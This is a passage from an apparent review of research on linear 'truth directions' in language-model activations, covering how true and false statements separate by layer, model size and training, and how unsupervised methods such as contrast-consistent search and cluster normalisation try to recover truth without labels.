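One of Vicidomini's comparisons suggests that the local component matters for statements too. On the CounterFact pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best single direction gave an AUROC of 0.79 and a full linear probe gave 0.85. On a mix of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction fell to 0.64, but the probe only slipped to 0.84. Harder questions alone would probably have lowered both scores. Vicidomini interprets the result as evidence that the truth direction varies with the material, so the direction of greatest variance suits none of it well, while a trained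 probe can use labels to find a compromise.

It is also unclear whether models use the shared direction. Ying and colleagues shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the shared direction and along task-specific ones while the model answered factual questions. Most of the task-specific directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the shared direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the shared direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can read but which plays no separate role in producing answers. If so, the shared boundary depends partly on the choice of training tasks, and a researcher without labels would have no reason to arrive at the same one.

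## How does the separation change with layer and model size?

The same set of statements produces different activations at every layer of a model. Most studies report results for a single layer, usually one where true and false statements are easy to tell apart. Comparisons across layers show that true and false statements separate only after some layers of processing, and that the direction of the separation can keep changing in later layers.

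### From opposed to aligned

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at a series of layers. In the early layers, the top two principal components show nothing related to truth. True and false statements then separate quickly in the early-middle layers. True and false conjunctions separate in later layers than single claims do, as one would expect if the model must evaluate both parts before combining them.

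Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements together with their negations at different layers. In early layers, the lines from false to true point in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement, so true affirmative statements are on the same side as false negated ones. The lines are later at right angles, as at layer 12, and then align in deeper layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the association feature comes first, and that a more abstract feature, which tracks truth in both kinds of statement, becomes more prominent later.

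Poulis and colleagues found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training a separate probe at each of its 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative city statements are nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 on. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always rank a false statement above a true one. From the middle layers on, the probes classify negated statements well.

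They also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along the general truth direction and how much along the polarity-dependent one. At layer 7 the shares are about 0.10 and 0.38. At layer 12 both are about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction has the larger share. If the shares are proportional to the squared lengths g² and q² of the two components, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. These values match the opposed and perpendicular stages in LLaMA-2-13B. *Truth is Universal* based its two-dimensional account on layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that this account describes a transition inside the model, not a lasting property of truth directions.

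The crossover changes the result of k-means clustering when a researcher centres affirmative and negated statements separately. The two clusters correspond to association while q is larger than g, and to truth once g is larger. Without labels, the two cases look the same because the four groups form a rectangle in both.

### Facts early, sums late

Poulis and colleagues designed nine sets of statements to test whether harder statements separate into true and false in later layers. The factual sets all require the same knowledge of which city is in which country, but they differ in how much work it takes to check a statement.

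| Set | Example or description | Where a probe becomes accurate |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two city statements joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| F4 | The same kind of count over five cities | Late, and only partly |
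| F5 | Counts for two countries over six cities | Late, and only partly |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | Much later than F0–F3 |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Much later than F0–F3 |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Much later than F0–F3 |

The wrong sums are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to detect them. At layer 12, where city statements already separate almost perfectly, the AUROC for one-operation sums is only about 0.65. By layer 25 these sums separate well, but true and false sums with two operations are still mixed, and those with three are more so.

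A model can solve F3, which looks like a counting task, by just checking whether both cities are in the named country. F3 separates about as early as F2, which suggests that the model uses this shortcut. To find out what makes F4 harder, Poulis and colleagues shortened its list. The AUROC had already fallen from nearly 1 to about 0.8 with three cities, and it fell little further with four or five. F4 therefore seems to be harder because it requires counting, not because its list is long.

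An AUROC of 0.8 is too low to suggest a density valley, since under the normal model the true and false means would be only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The model may never work out the count, or it may store the answer at another token or in a form that a hyperplane can't separate. Poulis and colleagues probed only the final token and didn't check the model's own answers, so their results don't distinguish these explanations. Sentence length also increases with difficulty in their data.

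The same limit on difficulty appeared in all four models tested, which were Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Probes from different late layers point in similar directions for the simple facts, but less so for the counts and sums.

### Choosing a layer

When researchers want only one layer, they often pick the one with the highest ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them:

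R = (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₀ − μ‖²) / (V₁ + V₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances within each class, summed over all coordinates. If half the statements are true, the difference between the averages accounts for R/(1 + R) of the total variance, so the rule picks the layer where this share is largest. That layer may not have the fewest activations near the boundary between true and false statements, because a probe can ignore most of the variance counted in V₁ and V₀.

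The layer where this ratio peaks may not be the best layer for transfer either. Bao and colleagues used the ratio to choose layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the general and polarity-dependent directions are equally strong at layer 12, so it is a poor layer for testing whether a probe handles negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a collection of mixed tasks may not have a single best layer.

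True and false statements tend to separate best near the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that the accuracy of truth probes peaks in middle layers for every model and dataset it tested. In Vicidomini's comparison of 14 small models on CounterFact statements, the peak comes between 36 and 63 per cent of the way through the model.

Vicidomini also investigated why truth becomes harder to read after the peak. Each layer adds two outputs to an activation, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In all 14 models, truth at the peak was easier to read from the attention output alone than from the whole activation. One layer later, the feed-forward output tended to push true statements towards the false side. Removing that output's component along the truth axis made truth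 easier to read in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction made no difference. He interprets this as late layers shifting from representing the fact to predicting the next word.

### Asking the model to judge

The activations also depend on the surrounding text. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the colon. For simple facts, the truth directions found this way were almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on these activations, and their accuracy fell sharply at some layers for city statements and their negations.

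Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" gave directions close to the original, so the question alone doesn't cause the change. A meaningless prefix followed by "Answer:" also moved the directions, but by less.

The instruction made some probes transfer better. At layer 25, it raised the average AUROC on the simple factual sets from 0.96 to 1.0 for a probe trained on one-operation sums. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. The meaningless prefix didn't have this effect. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

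One explanation is that the instruction brings out a common representation of truth. Another is that the activations at the colon reflect the answer the model is about to give, as they may in Long and colleagues' plots. That answer is the same for a true sum as for a true city statement. Both explanations predict the same result for easy statements, because the model judges those correctly.

A longer conversation can reverse the separation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it processed correct and incorrect yes-or-no answers to questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After this, the probes scored incorrect answers to new questions higher than correct ones.

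Adding opposite-day examples to the training data meant the probe had to find a direction that also works on them. The new probe worked on basic science questions, but a role-played conversation about chakras still reversed its scores on questions about that topic. Factual and non-factual answers become distinguishable about a third of the way through the model, and the reversal appears at the same depth and continues through the later layers, so choosing a different layer wouldn't avoid it. If the answers did form two clusters, the same answer could move from one to the other during a conversation.

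### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

The best-known evidence on model size comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared three LLaMA-2 models. They pooled statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", then plotted the top two principal components.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements group by surface features, such as whether they contain the token "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separate from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement. Both kinds separate along a common direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model.

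Because the directions in the middle model are opposed, if the statements formed two clusters along them, half the statements in each cluster would be true, as with association and negation. In the largest model, two clusters along the common direction would separate the true statements from the false ones. Whether unlabelled data could be enough to tell true statements from false ones in this collection may therefore depend on model size, although the plots don't establish a gap between the groups in any of the three models.

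Probes also transfer better in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark used three methods to train probes only on the two kinds of number comparison. In both the 13- and the 70-billion-parameter models, probes from all three methods classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish-word statements correctly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, transfer was weaker and depended more on the method. Probes that used the direction between the average true and false activations did worse than those trained with the other two methods.

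The effect of size on the model's behaviour is less uniform and depends on the probe direction. When Marks and Tegmark shifted activations of true statements by a logistic-regression direction trained on statements about cities, the 13-billion-parameter model's judgement moved 19 per cent of the way towards its judgement of false statements, compared with 99 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model. With the direction between the average activations of true and false statements, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, so the smaller model also has a direction that strongly influences its answers.

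### Other model families

Three models from one family are weak evidence for a claim about scale. Bao and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama-3.1 and Mistral by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on the negations. They used a lenient threshold, counting a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, which is chance level.

Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics each for Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the older, larger Llama-2-13B, which fits Bao and colleagues' view that general capability matters more than size.

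However, each model was tested at the layer where truth was most prominent. A model in which truth is most prominent before the polarity-dependent direction fades would fail the test even if its later layers handled negation well. This may partly explain the 8-billion-parameter model's failures, since a probe at layer 25 of the instruction-tuned version transfers well from city statements to their negations. The LLaMA-2-7B result is harder to explain this way. Its variance ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish words, so the other topics had little prominent separation at any layer.

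Vicidomini's 14 models are smaller but come from six families. For each one, he measured how often it completed CounterFact facts correctly and how well a linear probe classified 250 pairs of true and false CounterFact statements. The last column below shows the distance between the mean probe scores for true and false statements, estimated from the probe's AUROC by assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

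| Model | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Distance between means (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| phi-2 | 38% | 0.76 | 1.0 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, separation increases with model size and with the number of facts the model can complete. The pattern is weaker across families. For example, Phi-2 completes as many facts as Qwen2.5-3B, but its probe does no better than the one on the smallest Qwen model. None of the 14 models reaches the separation of two standard deviations needed for a dip between the true and false statements.

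How well a model has learned the facts may matter more than its size. On 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, the probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.989. Under the same normal model, the means would be 3.2 standard deviations apart and the density between them would fall to about 54 per cent of the peak. If a dataset mixes common and obscure facts, the common ones could form two groups while the obscure ones fill the space between them. Larger models would then show a clearer dip in density simply because they have learned more of the facts.

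Further training can also make the difference between true and false statements more prominent without making them much easier to separate. Vicidomini compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the version trained to follow instructions. Along the direction in which paired true and false statements differ most, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, while the AUROC of the full probe hardly changed, from 0.875 to 0.883. A method that looks for the largest difference would therefore do much better on the instruction-trained version.

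*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training largely preserves the truth direction for ordinary statements, since probes trained on one version of a model work on the other. For sycophantic answers, however, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth worked less well after post-training. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-8B and Llama-70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The almost ninefold difference in size had little effect on these scores compared with the clear effect of post-training.

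None of these comparisons includes models above 70 billion parameters or the strongest current models. The trend from surface features to a common truth direction may continue in those models, but these comparisons don't test this.

### How a truth direction could arise

Comparing finished models doesn't explain why a network trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that this happens because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that recognises one false claim can better predict the next.

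Their evidence from real text is modest. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1 per cent of event mentions with a definite label were labelled false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be labelled false 0.044 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. The label "false" means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so it would apply even to an accurate report that a meeting didn't take place. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

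To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on four-token sequences, each made up of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. "France Paris Japan Tokyo" would be a true sequence. In a false sequence, both attributes are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces the loss on the last token by the binary entropy H(ρ), where ρ is the share of sequences that are true. This reduction is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

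The trained layer detects truth by comparing the attribute it expects with the one it sees. Let x be the subject, y the attribute that follows it, and g(x) the correct attribute. Each token has one vector e for its role as an input and another, u, for its role as a prediction. In a simplified version with equal coefficients, the layer's weight matrix W acts as follows:

W e(x) = −α e(x) + β u(g(x))
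W e(y) = α e(g⁻¹(y)) − β u(y).

For "France Paris", the first line gives minus France plus a prediction of Paris, and the second gives France minus a prediction of Paris, so all the terms cancel. For "France Rome", four terms remain: minus France, plus Paris, plus Italy, minus Rome. A false pair therefore leaves a longer activation vector than a true one.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no hyperplane can separate the activations for true and false pairs at this stage, because the leftover terms point in a different direction for each false pair. Normalisation then rescales every activation to the same length. Suppose each activation has a component of 1 for its position in the sequence and another of 1 for its own token, and that the leftover terms of a false pair have a squared length of 2. After rescaling to length 1, the position component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√4 =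 0.50 for a false one, so a hyperplane at 0.6 separates them.

Normalisation also makes the model more confident in the attribute it has memorised for the second subject when the pair is true. True pairs produce shorter activations, so rescaling magnifies the rest of the activation more than it does for false pairs.

### What the mechanism predicts about clusters

In this idealised model, true and false pairs separate completely, because every true pair has the value 0.71 on the position component and every false pair has 0.50. Truth would also be prominent if there were hundreds of facts, because the variance due to individual tokens would be divided among hundreds of directions. Consistent with this, when Ravfogel and colleagues let the token vectors change during training, true and false sequences separated in the top two principal components after normalisation.

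The clean gap depends on perfect memory and on false attributes that are completely unlike the true ones. If the model had only partly memorised a fact, the terms for a true pair wouldn't fully cancel, and the pair's value would move towards 0.50. If "Austria" and "Germany" had similar vectors, confusing them would leave a smaller remainder, and the false pair's value would move towards 0.71. A real model using this mechanism should therefore have a clear valley for familiar facts with obviously wrong alternatives, and a shallower one or none for obscure facts and near misses. Vicidomini's results on common and obscure facts fit this prediction, but they would also fit any other mechanism that depends on the model's knowledge.

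The toy model has only one kind of relation between subject and attribute, so it provides little evidence about mixed collections. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on CounterFact sentences, using one relation at a time, and found that truth became linearly separable there too. They left open whether a direction learned for one relation works for another. The toy model also defines the "true" attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject, so a widespread misconception would count as true.

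The behaviour of a full-sized model supports part of the account. When a question about what language someone speaks followed two false sentences, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability than after true ones. Shifting the activations from the false average towards the true one raised this probability, even after false sentences.

### Separation during training

The toy model learns in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99 per cent true sequences, it memorises the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and then predicts the memorised attribute whether the first pair was true or false. The linear separation appears abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model has seen roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model becomes less confident in memorised attributes after a false pair. The second phase comes later when a larger share of sequences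 is true, and does not occur when all sequences are true and the attention weights are trainable.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same phases in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released copies saved during training. They gave it groups of CounterFact statements in which all the statements before the last one were true or all were false. They then used the probe to classify the context as true or false from the model's activations.

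| Training step | Final words completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memory improves quickly at first and separation more slowly, but the two phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that they overlap because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation creates it. Real models may therefore reach a similar result through a different mechanism. The highest AUROC at any checkpoint they tested was 0.835, which is again too low for a dip under the normal model.

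Models may not get steadily better at judging truth as they train. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested checkpoints saved during training by showing them obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asking about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between judging statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. The paper tested the models' answers rather than their activations, but if the activations change in the same way, two clusters could separate true from false statements at one checkpoint and plausible from implausible ones at the next.

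## Can clustering find truth without labels?

Clustering can find truth without labels for some sets of questions. It is most likely to work when a researcher gives the model each question twice, once with each possible answer, subtracts one activation from the other, and clusters the differences. But if something else affects those differences more than which answer is right, the clusters usually reflect that instead.

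### Clustering questions instead of statements

Burns and colleagues start from questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sentiment of the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. They write the question twice, followed once by "positive" and once by "negative". These two texts form a contrast pair. Exactly one has the right answer, and a researcher can write both without knowing which.

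Let h⁺ be the activation at the end of the text with the first answer, and h⁻ the activation at the end of the text with the second. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so clustering the raw activations would separate the "positive" endings from the "negative" ones. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average μ⁺ of all the first activations from each h⁺, and the average μ⁻ of all the second ones from each h⁻. The contrast difference is then

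c = (h⁺ − μ⁺) − (h⁻ − μ⁻).

Each question is now a single point. If the activations have a consistent truth direction, the questions whose first answer is right lie on one side of zero along that direction, and the rest lie on the other side.

One of their clustering methods finds the top principal component of these points and divides them at zero, so it looks for prominence. Burns and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that variance depends on the scale of a feature. A model could represent something with small numbers and enlarge them in a later layer. Their other method, bimodal salience search, is therefore insensitive to scale. It looks for the direction θ that minimises

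L(θ) = (V₋ + V₊) / V,

where V is the variance of all the points along θ, V₋ is the variance of those below zero, and V₊ is the variance of those above it. The search starts from 20 random directions, adjusts each one step by step, and keeps the one with the lowest value.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to searching directly for a density valley, but L measures how tight the two halves are, not how few points lie between them. L is 0 if each half sits at a single value and about 0.73 for one normal distribution centred at zero. It is 0.50 for points spread evenly along a line, with no valley, and 0.51 for two equal normal groups three standard deviations apart, where the density between the groups falls to 64 per cent of its peak. Because the search favours lower L, it would slightly favour the evenly spread points over the two groups.

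The best-known method from the same work, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels. The probe gives each text a probability of being right, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second, and training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when the probability for one of the two texts is near 0.

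### Why subtraction helps

Suppose right and wrong texts are normally distributed along the truth direction, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart. Single activations then form one hump. The difference h⁺ − h⁻ averages +2 when the first answer is right and −2 when the second one is, so the two groups of differences are 4 apart. If the noise in the two activations is independent, its variance doubles and its standard deviation grows only to √2. The separation is now

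4 / √2 ≈ 2.83 standard deviations.

The differences form two humps, and the density between them falls to 72 per cent of the peak. The best possible accuracy rises from 84 to 92 per cent.

Subtraction should increase the separation more than this for real pairs, because the two texts in a pair share nearly all their words. If a fraction ρ of the noise variance comes from what the texts have in common, subtraction cancels that part and the separation becomes 2.83/√(1 − ρ) standard deviations, which is 4 when ρ is 0.5 and 8.9 when ρ is 0.9. Subtraction also removes any effect of topic that is the same for both texts, so truth would replace topic as the direction of greatest variance in the mixture of statements about cities and Spanish words.

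Differences can therefore form clusters even when single activations do not. If the two texts in a pair share nine tenths of their noise, the differences will have two peaks even when the means of true and false texts are only half a standard deviation apart along a direction. A classifier given one text at a time would be right just 60 per cent of the time along that direction. Success with contrast differences is thus evidence that a model's activations carry truth in a consistent direction, but not that unpaired statements satisfy the cluster assumption.

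### How well the clusters match the answers

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, reading comprehension, logical inference and common sense. They took up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, with each of the two answers correct equally often, and used about nine different prompts per dataset. They trained on 60 per cent of the questions and tested on the rest. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

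| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | 70.1% |
| Bimodal salience search | 70.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Calibration here means adjusting the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time. None of the methods that work without labels can identify which side contains the true statements, so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one. On 400 test questions, this rule would raise the expected score of random guesses only to about 52 per cent.

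The clusters therefore match the right answers to some extent, and slightly better than the models' outputs do. But the labelled probe is more than 12 points more accurate, so the activations contain much information about the answers that the unlabelled methods do not recover. The accuracy of the two clustering methods also varied widely by model, from about 61 per cent on GPT-J to about 80 per cent on UnifiedQA.

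The two clustering methods performed about equally well on most models, but on T0 the top principal component reached 65 per cent and bimodal salience search reached 79 per cent. In that model, the direction with the most variance was apparently not the one with the clearest pair of groups.

Burns and colleagues take these accuracies as evidence that true and false examples are often well clustered among the differences, but accuracy alone can't establish that. If the two groups of differences were normally distributed, 70 per cent accuracy would put their means about 1.05 standard deviations apart. Even the labelled probe's 83.7 per cent would put them only 1.96 apart, just short of the distance needed for a dip in density between them. But these accuracies are averages over ten datasets, some of which are easier. CCS scored about 94 per cent on Amazon product reviews with DeBERTa. Under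 the same assumption, that would put the means 3.1 standard deviations apart, and the density between them would fall to about 59 per cent of the peak.

The paper's histogram shows the probabilities from a trained CCS probe, not positions along a direction. Converting a score into a probability stretches the middle of the scale and squeezes the ends. A single bell curve of scores centred on zero becomes two humps, one toward 0 and one toward 1, if its standard deviation exceeds √2. CCS is trained to make confident predictions, so the training itself can create the second hump.

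Burns and colleagues also tested whether the clusters only reflect a model's output. Before each question, they put a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of bimodal salience search rose from 80.0 to 83.4 per cent, while that of the top principal component fell from 78.8 to 76.7. The clusters evidently depend on something besides the output. However, a series of correct answers had a similar effect on the output, which suggests that the unfamiliar format lowered its accuracy. It is therefore less clear that the model encoded the correct answers but was induced not to output them.

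CCS has done worse on harder datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its accuracy was 67 per cent on GSM8K, 63 per cent on TruthfulQA and 53 per cent on Alpaca, even with the best layer and the better sign chosen for each dataset. The paper's own method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, without using activations. It reached 77, 91 and 68 per cent, so methods that aren't given labels can recover much more than CCS did on these datasets.

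### Other features that predict an answer

CCS is supposed to find truth because a statement and its denial must have opposite truth values. Farquhar and colleagues prove that properties other than truth also meet this requirement. Suppose a rule r assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the prompt contains "Banana" and 0 if it contains "Shed". If the probe gives p⁺ = r and p⁻ = 1 − r, the consistency loss is (r + 1 − r − 1)² = 0, and the confidence loss is min(r, 1 − r)² = 0 because either r or 1 − r is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, but it only detects which word is in the prompt.

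The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that any of them is linear or that training will find one. Requiring the probe to be linear may not rule out much, though, when activations have more coordinates than there are texts. Many solutions are then possible, and which one training finds depends on the training procedure and on which features are prominent.

In the Banana/Shed experiment, PCA and k-means failed too, and this is puzzling because they ran on contrast differences. Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so subtraction should cancel it along with the topic. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can survive. Their argument is easiest to follow with three signs:

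- s is +1 for the text with the first answer and −1 for the text with the second.
- a is +1 if the first answer is right and −1 if the second one is.
- w is +1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed".

A text is right when s equals a, so its truth value is the product sa. Suppose the model also computes the product sw, which records which answer came with which word. Leaving out noise, the activation is

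h = s·u + w·v + sa·t + sw·b,

where u, v, t and b are directions for the answer word, the added word, truth and the combination of the two words. If a and w are each balanced, centring removes u and subtraction removes v, which leaves

c = 2a·t + 2w·b.

The differences form four groups at the corners of a parallelogram. If t and b are perpendicular, the first principal component points along the longer one, and k-means with two clusters splits compact groups along that same direction. Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models represent such combinations, even for features with no obvious connection.

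The experiments fit this description. Chinchilla's activations for film reviews grouped mainly by the added word and, within each of those groups, more weakly by sentiment. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a passage, the first principal component corresponded to the right choice and the second to the added word, so PCA and k-means still found the right answers. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word, depending on its random start.

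The same distraction can therefore ruin the results on one dataset but not another, and without labels we can't tell which has happened. On DBpedia with T5-11B, a smaller model, every unlabelled method stayed near chance, while logistic regression, which uses labels, solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the information was present but not prominent. That is plausible, since Burns and colleagues' labelled probes averaged 85 per cent on held-out questions with a T5 model. But Farquhar and colleagues report logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, which could be high even if the activations contained little information about the answers.

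Alice's opinion about a review remains after subtraction for a more natural reason. The prompt describes her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so whether a given answer agrees with hers is useful for predicting text. In the formula, w becomes Alice's opinion and sw becomes agreement with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may not represent her beliefs at all. They might only reflect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

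### Removing the distraction first

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy called cluster normalisation, which clusters the data twice. They first average the two activations in each pair instead of subtracting them. Every term in the formula that contains s then cancels, leaving only w·v, so the averages still differ by added word but no longer by truth.

They then run HDBSCAN on the averages. This algorithm looks for dense groups separated by sparser regions and, unlike k-means, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. They set the minimum cluster size to five points. Finally, they centre and rescale the first and second activations separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, sw·b is the same for every first text, so centring removes it but keeps the variation in truth between questions. Low-density separation helps to find truth here by identifying a different feature,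 which centring can then remove.

The main tests used film reviews and Mistral-7B, with 70 per cent of the data for training.

| Method | Random words | Random words, normalised by cluster | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, normalised by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

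In the random-word experiment, cluster normalisation recovers most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy is still at least 13 points below that of the labelled probe. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helps CCS a great deal but barely helps the top principal component. Tests on five other models gave broadly similar results, although Phi-2 did worse with cluster normalisation in the Alice experiment.

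The method depends on the pair averages not clustering by the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues list as something to investigate further. It could fail on film reviews. Averaging the two texts in a pair cancels the truth of the final answer but keeps the review's sentiment, because both texts contain the same review. If HDBSCAN divided the reviews into positive and negative ones, the answer "positive" would be right for every question in one cluster and wrong for every question in the other. Centring within clusters would then remove truth along with the distraction. The accuracy of about 0.8 suggests that this mostly didn't happen in their data.

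Cluster normalisation also can't correct for the effect of the prompt. On the CommonClaim statements, Mistral-7B's top principal component was 66 per cent accurate with a plain question and 79 per cent accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths. A probe trained on labels scored 81 per cent with either prompt, so the instruction seems to have made truth more prominent without making true and false statements easier to separate. Normalising by cluster changed none of these scores by more than a percentage point.

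Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce one of the original failures in three smaller models. Farquhar and colleagues had written prompts in which Alice refuses to classify anything as a company because she dislikes capitalism. With these prompts, nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B gave Alice's wrong answer on passages about companies, though PCA and k-means remained accurate. In Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, the top principal component was right on every company passage, though the model's own accuracy on them had fallen from 96 to 39 per cent.

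This is one of the better examples of clustering finding the right answer when a model's output doesn't. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely explanation is model size, because the smaller models represent Alice's implied opinion less cleanly. If so, clustering would have more trouble finding the truth in larger models, because they would represent more points of view clearly. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer isn't enough to establish that.

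### Pairs that differ in more than truth

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS works when it does. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B using only one of the two loss terms at a time. On five datasets where full CCS scored 87 to 100 per cent, probes trained with the consistency term scored 60 to 70 per cent, and those trained with the confidence term scored 81 to 100 per cent.

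The confidence term favours directions with high variance, because large scores produce confident probabilities. The consistency term does not, because along a direction where activations barely vary, both probabilities stay near 0.5 and add up to about 1 regardless of the text. Much of CCS's success therefore seems to come from favouring high-variance directions, as PCA does. This helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

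Schouten and Bloem replace both terms with one calculation. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations of a pair, their method looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximises

Σ (w · (x⁺ − x⁻))² − Σ [(w · x⁺)² + (w · x⁻)²] = −2 Σ (w · x⁺)(w · x⁻).

The product on the right is negative when the members of a pair fall on opposite sides of zero. Variation that is unrelated between the two texts doesn't raise a direction's score, and variation they share lowers it. Finding the best direction is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. The method also ranks all the other directions by eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the pairs contrast along each one.

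The eigenvalue method outperformed the top principal component mainly at the full stop. There, the first principal component of the differences was 51 per cent accurate on the city statements, and the second was 97 per cent accurate. On product reviews, the first was 53 per cent accurate and the second 92 per cent. On number comparisons, truth appeared only in the fourth component. The eigenvalue method scored 99, 93 and 93 per cent on the three datasets. Even with one topic and matched pairs, truth was not always the most prominent difference in this model, but the pairing contained enough information to find it without labels.

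The eigenvalues can also show that the pairs don't isolate a single feature. For product reviews, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. For COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, two stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked whether an answer was pleasant. For example, guests who "went hungry" and guests who "were gracious" scored at opposite ends. The first direction was no better than chance at finding the right answer, while the second was 70 per cent accurate.

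Identifying the second direction as truth still required labels. A single large eigenvalue wouldn't be enough to identify truth either, because agreement with Alice could produce one if it was much stronger than truth.

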